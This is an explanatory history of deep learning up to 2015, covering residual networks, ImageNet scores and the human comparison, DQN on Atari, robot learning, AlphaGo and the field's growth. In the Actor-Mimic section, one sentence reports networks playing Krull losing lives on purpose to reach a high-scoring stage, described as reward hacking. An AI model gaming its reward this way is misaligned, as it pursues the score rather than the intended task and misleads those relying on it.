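This was puzzling because a deeper network can always match a shallower one in principle. Adding 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged to a trained 18-layer network gives a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. Weights that good therefore existed, but gradient descent didn't find them, and training for three times as long didn't help. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients an unlikely cause, since they used batch normalisation and had checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the question open. Later accounts, such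 as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), still attribute the problem to vanishing or exploding gradients.

A residual connection carries the input x of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output:

y = F(x) + x

F is the function that the block's layers compute, for example two convolutions with a rectified unit between them. The block has to learn only the difference between the desired output and its input. If an input of 5 should become 5.2, F has to produce 0.2. If the best thing a block can do is pass its input on, gradient descent can push the weights in F towards zero, and y becomes x. A plain block with weights near zero would output values near zero. For it to copy its input, gradient descent would have to find a particular combination of weights across several layers.

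The connection also helps errors propagate back through the network, because the derivative of y with respect to x is F′(x) + 1, which stays close to one when F′(x) is close to zero. This would matter most in a network whose gradients do vanish.

The design assumes that most blocks need to make only small changes. In support of this, He and colleagues found that layers in residual networks generally had smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and that the outputs got smaller as they added layers. The connections add no weights and almost no computation, so the 34-layer comparison is fair. They may reduce the difficulty of training deeper networks without removing it. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without residual connections and by 1.5 with them.

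On ImageNet, accuracy kept improving up to 152 layers. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of a 19-layer network from 2014, because its blocks reduced the number of values before each computationally intensive convolution. Adding layers did not always help on smaller datasets. On a collection of 50,000 small training images, a 1,202-layer network fitted the training set almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a 110-layer network. In this case, He and colleagues attributed the higher error to overfitting.

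### The ImageNet results from 2011 to 2015

The earlier winning scores come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest. Some teams also trained on images from outside the contest, so the last column gives their results without those images.

| Year | Best system | Top-5 error | Contest images only |
|---|---|---|---|
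| 2011 | Hand-designed features with linear classifiers | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Average of seven networks | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Average of several networks | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Average of several networks (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Average of six residual networks | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The organisers changed some categories between 2011 and 2012 but then kept the same test images, so scores from 2012 onward are directly comparable. Single networks had higher error rates than these averages of several networks, but their error fell just as steeply, so averaging doesn't account for the progress. Among networks trained only on the contest's images, the winning team's best single network had a validation error of 18.2% in 2012, 7.9% in 2014 and 4.5% in 2015.

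The comparison with people depends on whether an error rate comes from one network or an average of several. In February 2015, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, against a human figure of 5.1%, and claimed to be the first to surpass human performance "on this visual recognition challenge". Ioffe and Szegedy reported 4.8% the same month. Both teams averaged several networks, and their best single networks had errors of 5.7% and 5.8%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits December's residual network with being the first to beat the human figure. That is wrong for combined systems, although the 152-layer residual network did get below 5.1% on its own.

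### One trained person and 1,500 photographs

Russakovsky and colleagues measured human accuracy with a web page, written by co-author Andrej Karpathy, that showed a test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The person chose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories were on the list, so the test relied on two people who practised beforehand. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 and labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. They averaged about an image a minute, but some dog breeds took several minutes.

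A score of 5.1% on 1,500 images means 76 mistakes, which is few enough that the 95% confidence interval for that one person's error rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The February results fall inside this interval, so they don't show that the networks were better than even this one person. December's 3.6% falls below it, but that score came from six networks combined, and people can combine their answers too. On 204 photographs that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet had an error of 4.9%. The 2.4% figure favours the people, since it assumes that someone always knows which of them is right, but it suggests that a small group would do much better than either person alone.

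The organisers examined the person's 76 mistakes and the 102 that GoogLeNet made on the same photographs. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Person | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the category existed | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Several objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
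| Colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

About two-thirds of the person's mistakes came from not knowing the categories well enough. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that more study would have prevented many of them. GoogLeNet had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and rarely confused breeds, but it failed on images the person found easy, such as an ant on a stem or a photograph with a filter. The test therefore favours a system that can remember many fine distinctions. A person who scored the same as a network would still be better at recognising a familiar object in an unusual picture.

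### What 1,000 categories leave out

Every contest photograph has exactly one correct label from a fixed list, so a system never has to recognise that a picture contains nothing on the list. The contest also includes no images altered to fool a network. Accuracy varies widely between categories, which the average does not show. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry up to 2014 for each category and found perfect accuracy on 121 categories, but as little as 59% on the hardest, which included hooks, water bottles and restaurants.

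Naming one object is also much easier than finding all of them. COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, is used to test whether a system can draw a box around each object and name it. When He and colleagues put a 101-layer residual network into an existing detection system, its score on COCO's standard measure rose from 21.2 to 27.2 out of 100. The improvement shows that the network's learned features were useful beyond ImageNet. But the score was still low, and detection remained far from solved in 2015, even though classification seemed to be.

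The organisers estimated from the human test that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that a third of the images fit more than one category. The 152-layer network's top-5 error on these images was 4.5%. If 12% of the labels are wrong, the network's five guesses must have included the dataset's incorrect label on at least 7% of the images. A network can learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, from a million examples, and the person in the human test had far less opportunity to do so.

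### Repeated testing and new images

The contest kept the correct answers for its test images secret and let teams submit predictions to a server at most twice a week. In 2015 a team at Baidu claimed an error of 4.58%, which The Register (2015) compared with Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The team's paper, *Deep Image* (2015), described a "brute force" approach using a purpose-built supercomputer. On 2 June the organisers reported on the ImageNet (2015) website that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team had made more than 40 of these in five days. The organisers said that the results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked the team not to enter again for 12 months.

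The team apologised for exceeding the limit, which it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

Extra submissions help because a team can try many slight variations of its system and report the luckiest. The test set has 100,000 images, so a system with a true error of 4.6% will typically score within 0.07 points of it. If 200 equally good systems made independent mistakes, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 points through luck, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. Variations on one system share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A team can also use the scores to decide what to develop next, which gradually fits its designs to the test images.

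The same worry applied to the whole field, because everyone had been testing on the same images since 2012. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested systems on new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped significantly, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) still described the drop as unexplained. But the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. Later systems therefore lost the least accuracy on the new photographs, whereas they should have lost the most if years of repeated testing had produced the improvement.

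## 2015: learning from reward, from Atari games to robots and Go

A network that labels photographs learns from correct answers, but the only feedback in a video game is a score, which may change long after the action that earned the points. In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, reported in *Nature* that one network design could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. The same year, researchers at Berkeley trained a robot to turn camera images directly into arm movements, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player at the board game Go.

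### The value of an action

DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learns an action value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This value is the total future reward a player can expect after taking that action and then choosing the best action at every later step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ, a number slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. A player who knew the true values could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value.

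Nobody knows the true values, but they must be consistent with each other. The value of an action has to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, turns this into a training rule. When action a earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the target is

Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. Gradient descent then moves Q(s, a) towards Y, with a learning rate α:

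w := w + α(Y − Q(s, a)) × dQ/dw

In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose that moving left earns 1 point, that the network had estimated this move's value, Q, as 4, and that its estimates for the three actions in the next state are 3, 5 and 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the network has a single adjustable weight, w, with dQ/dw = 2.

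- Target: Y = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.
- Error: 5.5 − 4 = 1.5.
- Step, with a learning rate of 0.1: w increases by 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3.
- New value of moving left: 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6.

The 5 in the target is only the network's own guess, and early in training such guesses are useless. The real information comes from the rewards. The network first learns accurate values for the actions just before a reward, then for the actions before those, and so on backwards through the game.

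### Keeping the training steady

Neural networks had learned backgammon from reward about twenty years earlier. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind's first account of its method, suggested that faster hardware and deeper networks might now take the approach much further. But training a large network this way tends to be unstable, and DQN relied on two techniques to counter this.

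The first is experience replay. Consecutive screens are almost identical, so a network that trains on them in order adjusts its weights to one part of the game and can lose what it learned about the rest. DQN stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) in a memory of a million frames and trains on records drawn at random. This mixes old and new experience and lets the network learn from a rare event more than once. DQN performed much worse when DeepMind turned replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a version of DQN that sampled some records more often than others beat the original on 41 of 49 games.

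The other remedy is to compute the target with a separate target network, a copy of the network whose weights stay fixed for many steps. In the Breakout example, the next screen looks much like the current one, so the same weight probably affects its value too. If the slope there is also 2, the step raises the next state's best value from 5 to 5.6 and the target to 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04. The gap between target and value only shrinks from 1.5 to 1.44. With a slope of 2.5, it would grow to 1.58, and the values could keep climbing without limit. If a target network holds the target at 5.5, the gap shrinks to 0.9. The program copies the current weights into the target network at regular intervals, so the target still improves, but in stages.

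DQN could still overestimate the value of actions because it used the highest of several imperfect estimates. If three actions are all worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4, 5 and 6, the estimates are right on average but their maximum is 6. If all 18 actions of an Atari controller are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by 17/19, or about 0.9, on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that DQN's values were sometimes far too high and that in some games its scores fell when the overestimation began. The paper's version, Double DQN, picks the best next action with the current network but takes its value from the target network, so an action that one network overrates is less likely to get an inflated value. This reduced the overestimation and led to much higher scores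 on several games, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every game tested except Montezuma's Revenge.

### Forty-nine games and one tester

DQN takes in the last four screens, since a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers and one ordinary hidden layer, with about 1.5 million weights, turn these screens into a value for every action. The program usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes acts at random, so that it also tries actions it currently rates poorly. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a fresh network for each. Training on one game took 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and ran for about a week on one GPU.

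DeepMind compared the results with those of a professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%:

100 × (DQN − random) / (tester − random)

DQN scored above 75% of the human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) described its level on these games as "super-human", but DeepMind had chosen 75% as the threshold for performance comparable to a person's. The tester had also practised each game for only about two hours. The comparison therefore shows that DQN could reach a good human score, not that it learned as quickly as a person.

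DQN learned almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. In a later test by van Hasselt and colleagues, which started each game from a position that a human player had reached, random play scored 25 points, DQN 50 and the human 4,182. That puts DQN at 0.6% on the scale above. The player in this game has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. If that took ten particular actions in a row, random play with 18 actions to choose from would find them about once in 18¹⁰, or 3.6 trillion, attempts. The true odds are better because many routes work, but until the network receives a reward, it has no information about which actions lead to one.

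*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) traced the failure to this combination of rare rewards and random exploration. Hosu and Rebedea had training games begin at points saved during human play, which brought later rewards within reach and improved the score substantially. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) describes two later methods whose inventors each claimed to be the first to complete the game's first level. Both still relied on human play to find what random exploration could not, one by imitating an expert player and the other by learning from YouTube videos.

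### One network for several games

When each game has its own network, what one network learns in Pong can't help another play Breakout, even though both games involve hitting a moving ball with a paddle. Parisotto and colleagues at the University of Toronto first trained an expert DQN on each of eight games, then trained one network of the same size to copy all eight experts. Copying the action values directly worked badly because they are far larger in some games than in others. The researchers therefore used softmax to turn each expert's values into action probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 in every game, and trained the new network to match them through supervised learning.

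The combined network's average score ranged from 28% of the expert's on Seaquest to 288% on Atlantis. Parisotto and colleagues described it as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, though its scores on Crazy Climber (59%) and Space Invaders (68%) were well below the expert's. Still, one network with no more weights than a single expert had learned to play several quite different games.

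They also tested whether earlier training helps with a new game. They trained a larger network on 13 games, used its weights as the starting point for a DQN on each of seven others, and compared this with starting from random weights. After three million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 216 and the randomly initialized one scored 29. The benefit was also large in Video Pinball, another paddle game, and, with one version of the method, in Star Gunner. Two games showed a small early gain that soon faded, and Gopher showed no clear benefit. In Robotank, the only game with a first-person 3D view, the pretrained network did worse, scoring 23 after ten million frames against 34 for random starting weights. Transfer worked where the games had something in common, which is weak evidence that the network had learned to play video games in general.

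The researchers described networks playing Krull as losing lives on purpose to quickly reach a stage where random jumping scored highly. This was an early example of reward hacking.

### Learning on a real robot

A robot can't practise for five weeks to learn one movement. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with only tens of minutes of practice. Their network took in a camera image and the arm's joint angles and velocities, and output a torque for each of the arm's seven joints twenty times a second. It had 92,000 weights, whereas comparable trial-and-error methods generally struggled with more than about 100.

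The researchers kept the amount of practice low with guided policy search, which uses reinforcement learning to produce examples and supervised learning to train the network on them:

1. The target object starts in one of several known positions. For each position, the robot tries out a simple controller that computes torques as weighted sums of measurements such as joint angles and the distance to the target.
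2. From these attempts, the program estimates how the arm responds to torques and improves the controller. It limits each change, because the estimate is reliable only near the movements the robot has already tried.
3. The network learns to produce the same torques from the camera image, without receiving the object's position.
4. The program adjusts the controllers so that they stay close to what the network does, and the process repeats.

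Without the last step, small errors would compound. A slightly wrong torque puts the arm somewhere the controllers never took it. The network has no relevant examples there, so it makes a larger error, which moves the arm even further away. Bringing the controllers closer to the network's behaviour produces examples for the situations the network gets into.

The controllers needed the exact position of the target, so during training the robot usually held the target in its left hand and worked on it with its right. The researchers covered the left arm with cloth to keep the network from learning to find the target by looking at the arm, which would not be there later.

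Levine and colleagues also left out the pooling used in ImageNet networks, because it discards the exact positions a robot needs for grasping. Their vision layers instead computed the average position of each learned feature in the image. To save practice time, they first trained these layers to predict the object's position from 1,000 images, starting with some weights from a network trained on ImageNet.

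In tests of the simple controllers alone, the robot learned tasks such as stacking Lego blocks in about ten minutes each, including three to four minutes of movement. These controllers still worked when the target was a centimetre out of place. The full networks learned to hang up a coat hanger, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, put the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Training vision and control together gave more consistent results than training them separately. But each network learned only one task, and training used the object's known position. The trained network could then handle new positions within the range it had practised.

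### AlphaGo's networks

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. Chess programs kept the search manageable by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that judged Go positions well. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to make these judgements from games.

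AlphaGo's policy network is a 13-layer convolutional network that gives a probability to every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. The network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made every move the network had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This also penalises good moves in lost games, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The improved copy won over 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

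The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, it overfitted badly. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could memorise the game and its winner. DeepMind solved this by having the improved policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and training the value network on only one position from each. The mean squared error on new positions fell from 0.37 to 0.23, about the same as on the training positions.

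### Choosing a move

AlphaGo combines these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The best earlier Go programs already used this kind of search. At each position, it follows the move with the highest sum of Q, its average result so far, and a bonus u:

u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried this move, "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in the position, and c is a constant set to 5. Suppose move A has P = 0.5, N = 15 and Q = 0.1, and move B has P = 0.2, N = 1 and Q = −0.2. With 16 total visits, the bonuses are 5 × 0.5 × 4 / 16 = 0.63 for A and 5 × 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 2 for B. B's sum is 1.8 and A's is 0.73, so the search tries B, although B's one result so far was worse than A's Q. After three more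 visits to B with no improvement in Q, the sums are 0.67 for B and 0.78 for A, and the search goes back to A.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of it. One is the value network's estimate, and the other is the result of a rollout, a game that a much faster and cruder policy plays to the end from that position. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the position gets (0.4 − 1) / 2 = −0.3, and the program updates Q for every move leading to that position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most.

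Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it. They used Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test | 1,929 |
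| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Search and rollouts, with neither network | 1,457 |

AlphaGo's strength came from combining its two networks with search. The networks added more than 1,400 rating points to the search, but without search the policy network was weaker than existing commercial programs. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

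### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

From 5 to 9 October 2015, that version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, and won all five formal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 as the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed less time to think. Given the players' ratings (Fan Hui's was 2,908), AlphaGo would be expected to win about 79% of games, which is closer to its overall record of eight wins in ten than to the 5–0 score.

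The match led people to revise their estimates of when computers would master Go. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought such a win was "at least a decade away", but two of the three works they cited for this date from 2000 and 2002, and the third is a 2014 article in *Wired*. The best earlier programs had already reached a strong amateur level. AlphaGo was still a large improvement, winning 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on one machine.

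Many Go players doubted that AlphaGo could beat the very best. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. In March 2016 he lost 4–1 to an improved version of the program. Observers who had thought the top players were still years ahead, even after AlphaGo beat the European champion, had to give up that belief. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that commentators first took for a mistake but that proved to be strong, and some observers changed their minds about how a program trained on human games would play. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo misjudged the position following an unexpected move, which showed that the program still had serious weaknesses.

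### Human games and built-in rules

AlphaGo relied more on human knowledge than DQN did. The original policy network, trained only on human games, worked better in the search than the stronger copy improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a variety of good moves, whereas the copy concentrated on a single best one. The rollout policy used small hand-designed patterns and learned from another eight million positions in human games.

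The networks also received 48 descriptions of each position, including how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a common tactical chase called a ladder. A policy network that received only the stones and the recent moves predicted human moves almost as well (54.7% of the time, compared with 55.4%), but a version of AlphaGo that used it won only 34% of games against the standard version. Finally, the search used the exact rules of Go to work out the position after each move, whereas DQN had no such rules and never looked ahead.

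DeepMind removed most of these aids over the next few years. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned Go entirely from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which used one design for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaGo had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means. AlphaZero didn't use this, because it isn't true of chess, yet it played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game for its search. MuZero, introduced in 2019, searched with a model of the game it had learned, and could play both Atari games and Go.

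## How far deep learning dominated AI research by the end of 2015

By the end of 2015 deep learning had the best results in image and speech recognition, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had laboratories working on it. But only about a tenth of the papers at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the two main machine-learning conferences, were about deep learning. How far it dominated AI research depends on whether one counts results, papers, or money and people.

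### Where other methods still led

Deep learning's lead was less clear outside image and speech recognition. In translation it had only roughly matched older methods by the end of 2014, and AlphaGo still depended on tree search. The best chess programs of the time used no neural network.

Older methods also led in planning and theorem proving. A planning program takes a list of possible actions, each with its required conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. A theorem prover applies rules of logic to a set of axioms until it derives the statement it was given to prove. Both need long chains of steps with no mistakes, whereas a network trained on examples gives answers that are usually right. An accuracy of 95% is very good for an image classifier, but a 50-step proof in which each step had an independent 95% chance of being correct would be valid only about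 8% of the time.

In much of robotics, no method worked well. The researchers who spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2015 said that robots could do various tasks while standing still but were poor at walking and usually couldn't get up after a fall. At NIPS that December, Sergey Levine began a talk with videos from a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which robots kept falling over as they tried to walk or open a door. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, he then showed his own robots opening a door and screwing on a bottle cap. The contrast impressed her, but it makes deep learning look somewhat more capable than it was, because learning to use an arm doesn't solve the problem of walking.

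HIIG's *The state of AI in 2015* (2016), a review from a Berlin research institute, named IBM's Watson as the leading example of AI, rather than a deep learning system. Watson, which had beaten the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined many existing question-answering programs and relied heavily on word patterns.

### Papers and attendance

In *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), the theorist Sébastien Bubeck put deep learning's share of NIPS papers at 10%, or about 40 of the 403 accepted. That is roughly twice as many as on convex optimisation, the study of functions in which every local minimum is also a global one. But a reviewer for the IEEE Signal Processing Society described the conference as "overtaken by a disproportionate number of papers in deep learning". The two accounts may differ partly over which papers count as deep learning. The reviewer listed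 several papers on training neural networks under optimisation, and a stricter count could exclude them.

Counts over longer periods show a steep rise, much of which came after 2015. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) examined about 131,000 computer science papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, and classed a paper as deep learning if its abstract contained enough of the field's typical terms. The share rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, but the second figure averages several years of growth, so it doesn't give the share in 2015. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used a different collection, limited to AI, and found that deep learning grew from a negligible share in 2012 to about 30% in 2019. Deep learning was still rare outside computing in 2018, at about 1% of papers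 in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences, according to *Deep Learning in Science* (2020).

Deep learning could be the leading method without a majority of papers because its rivals were divided. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) tracked how often abstracts mentioned neural networks and four competing approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. The approaches competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, and neural networks pulled ahead after 2012. Deep learning papers were also cited more often, averaging 6.2 citations a year in Klinger and colleagues' data, compared with 2.5 for other papers.

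Attendance at NIPS grew much faster in 2015 than submissions did. Krakovna reported that almost 4,000 people came and that attendance had "almost doubled" since 2014. Neil Lawrence, in *the importance of being earnest* (2015), put the increase at over 1,400 people, or nearly 60%. His figures imply about 2,400 people in 2014 and 3,800 in 2015, which fits Krakovna's total but not her growth rate. She may have been thinking of the tutorials, where attendance did double. Submissions rose by only 10%, from 1,678 to 1,838, and accepted papers fell slightly, from 411 to 403. Lawrence concluded that many of the newcomers had come to find out what was going on.

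### Companies, tools and people

Corporate interest had grown quickly. Facebook announced its AI laboratory at NIPS in 2013 and opened a branch in Paris in June 2015. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and also recruited the whole Toronto team that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Clark (2015) reported in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* that Google went from sporadic use of deep learning in 2012 to using it in thousands of projects in 2015, though that count doesn't measure how much each project depended on it. Other companies also described wide use. Microsoft reported using deep learning in Office, Bing and its advertising. At Baidu, the head of the Institute of Deep Learning listed company awards for work on speech, vision, advertising and search ranking.

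In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, for anyone to use and modify. With such a framework, a programmer describes the layers and the loss function, and the software computes the gradients and runs the arithmetic on GPUs. Researchers no longer have to derive and program the gradients for every new design. Earlier frameworks, such as Theano and Caffe, had come from universities. By 2019 only two main contenders remained, TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, according to The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*.

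TensorFlow's release partly addressed a complaint from earlier that year. Chris Olah, one of the researchers who spoke to Open Philanthropy, had said that Google's powerful software made large experiments easier and that many researchers outside companies had nothing equivalent. TensorFlow gave them the software but not Google's computers or data. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that such openness also helps companies attract scientists who want to publish, trains future employees in the company's tools, and can make those tools a standard that favours the company's cloud services. They add that free frameworks make it easier to enter the field but also steer newcomers towards methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

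The list of authors at NIPS reflects the same shift. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2014 Venue Overview* lists 36 author affiliations with Google, which ranked behind Microsoft and four universities. Its *NIPS 2015 Venue Overview* puts Google first with 69, followed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 53. Not all of Google's authors worked on deep learning, but two of the three speakers who gave the 2015 tutorial on the subject had company posts. The programme from NIPS (2015) lists Hinton under both Toronto and Google, LeCun under both New York University and Facebook, and Bengio under a university alone.

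Jurowetzki and colleagues measured how far this pattern extended by following the affiliations of 60,701 AI researchers on their papers between 2000 and 2020. About 8% moved from a university or public institute to a company, and more people moved in that direction than back. Academics who had published a deep learning paper were about 76% more likely to move to a company the following year than others of the same seniority, gender and field (a coefficient of 0.568 in a Cox model). After the model also took account of citations, number of papers and co-authors, they were about 19% more likely to move (a coefficient of 0.177). Most of the difference therefore seems to come from companies recruiting well-connected and highly cited people, many of whom worked on deep learning.

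### The review in *Nature*

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) made the case for the method in *Deep learning*, a review published in *Nature* on 28 May. They credited it with dramatic improvements in speech recognition, in object recognition and detection, and in fields outside perception, such as drug discovery and genomics. The review soon became a standard reference. *Deep Learning in Science* counted 3,542 citations to it in papers published up to 2018, compared with 2,160 for the paper on residual networks.

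They expected the methods to change, and thought unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term. They also discussed networks that can read from and write to a separate memory, and recurrent networks that use reinforcement learning to decide which part of an image to look at.

The main argument for unsupervised learning was that there was several orders of magnitude more unlabelled data than labelled data. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, a 2016 lecture abstract, LeCun argued that machines would need to train on unlabelled data to acquire a kind of common sense. In an O'Reilly interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Ilya Sutskever proposed judging unsupervised learning by whether a system that had first watched a lot of unlabelled video, for example, could then learn to recognise objects more accurately. He said that nobody had achieved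 this yet. Language models later passed a similar test by learning to predict words in ordinary text before training on labelled examples. By 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues described such models as the de facto standard in language processing.

### Schmidhuber's objection

The review's history of the field drew a sharp reply in June from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group had developed LSTM. Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, took the title from a name the three authors had jokingly given themselves. He accused them of citing each other heavily while leaving out the people who had invented the methods. His main examples were these:

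| Subject | LeCun and colleagues' account | Earlier work Schmidhuber cites |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | A Canadian-funded group revived interest around 2006 | Ivakhnenko and Lapa trained deep networks in 1965, and Ivakhnenko described one with eight layers in 1971 |
| Backpropagation | They cite their own papers and a few others | Linnainmaa published the modern form in 1970, and Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1982 |
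| Unsupervised training of starting weights | They cite their own work since 2006 | Schmidhuber did this with recurrent networks in the early 1990s |
| Convolutional networks | Most researchers ignored them until 2012 | A convolutional system won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with half the human error rate |
| Speech recognition | Neural networks succeeded in 2009 and 2012 | LSTM networks beat older systems on some tasks in 2007 |

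Schmidhuber was also defending his own record, since several of his nine points concern work by his group. But his complaint about backpropagation doesn't concern his group's work, because neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos belonged to it. He distinguished between inventing a method and popularising it, and by that distinction the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams deserves credit for popularising backpropagation. His point about the traffic-sign contest is a weaker correction, because one laboratory can win a contest with a method that most of its field ignores, and most vision researchers switched to deep learning only after 2012.

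The earlier result helps explain the success of 2012. Schmidhuber described the Toronto network as very similar to the 2011 system, and he cited a record his group set in 2010 as evidence that better hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. He and his opponents largely agreed, at least, that hardware was important.

### Costs that researchers named at the time

In the spring of 2015, Olah told Open Philanthropy that companies were attracting a large fraction of academic researchers, especially in deep learning. He thought this could be a problem if less research was published, if research became less transparent, or if short-term goals displaced long-term ones.

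Companies showed little sign in 2015 of keeping their research to themselves. Clark noted that the large laboratories published much of it, and Google's Atari work had appeared on the cover of *Nature*. Later figures from Jurowetzki and colleagues show that company researchers averaged 0.79 papers a year, somewhat fewer than the 0.96 averaged by academics. Published results could still be hard to check because, according to Olah, deep learning papers often left out training details that other researchers would need to reproduce them.

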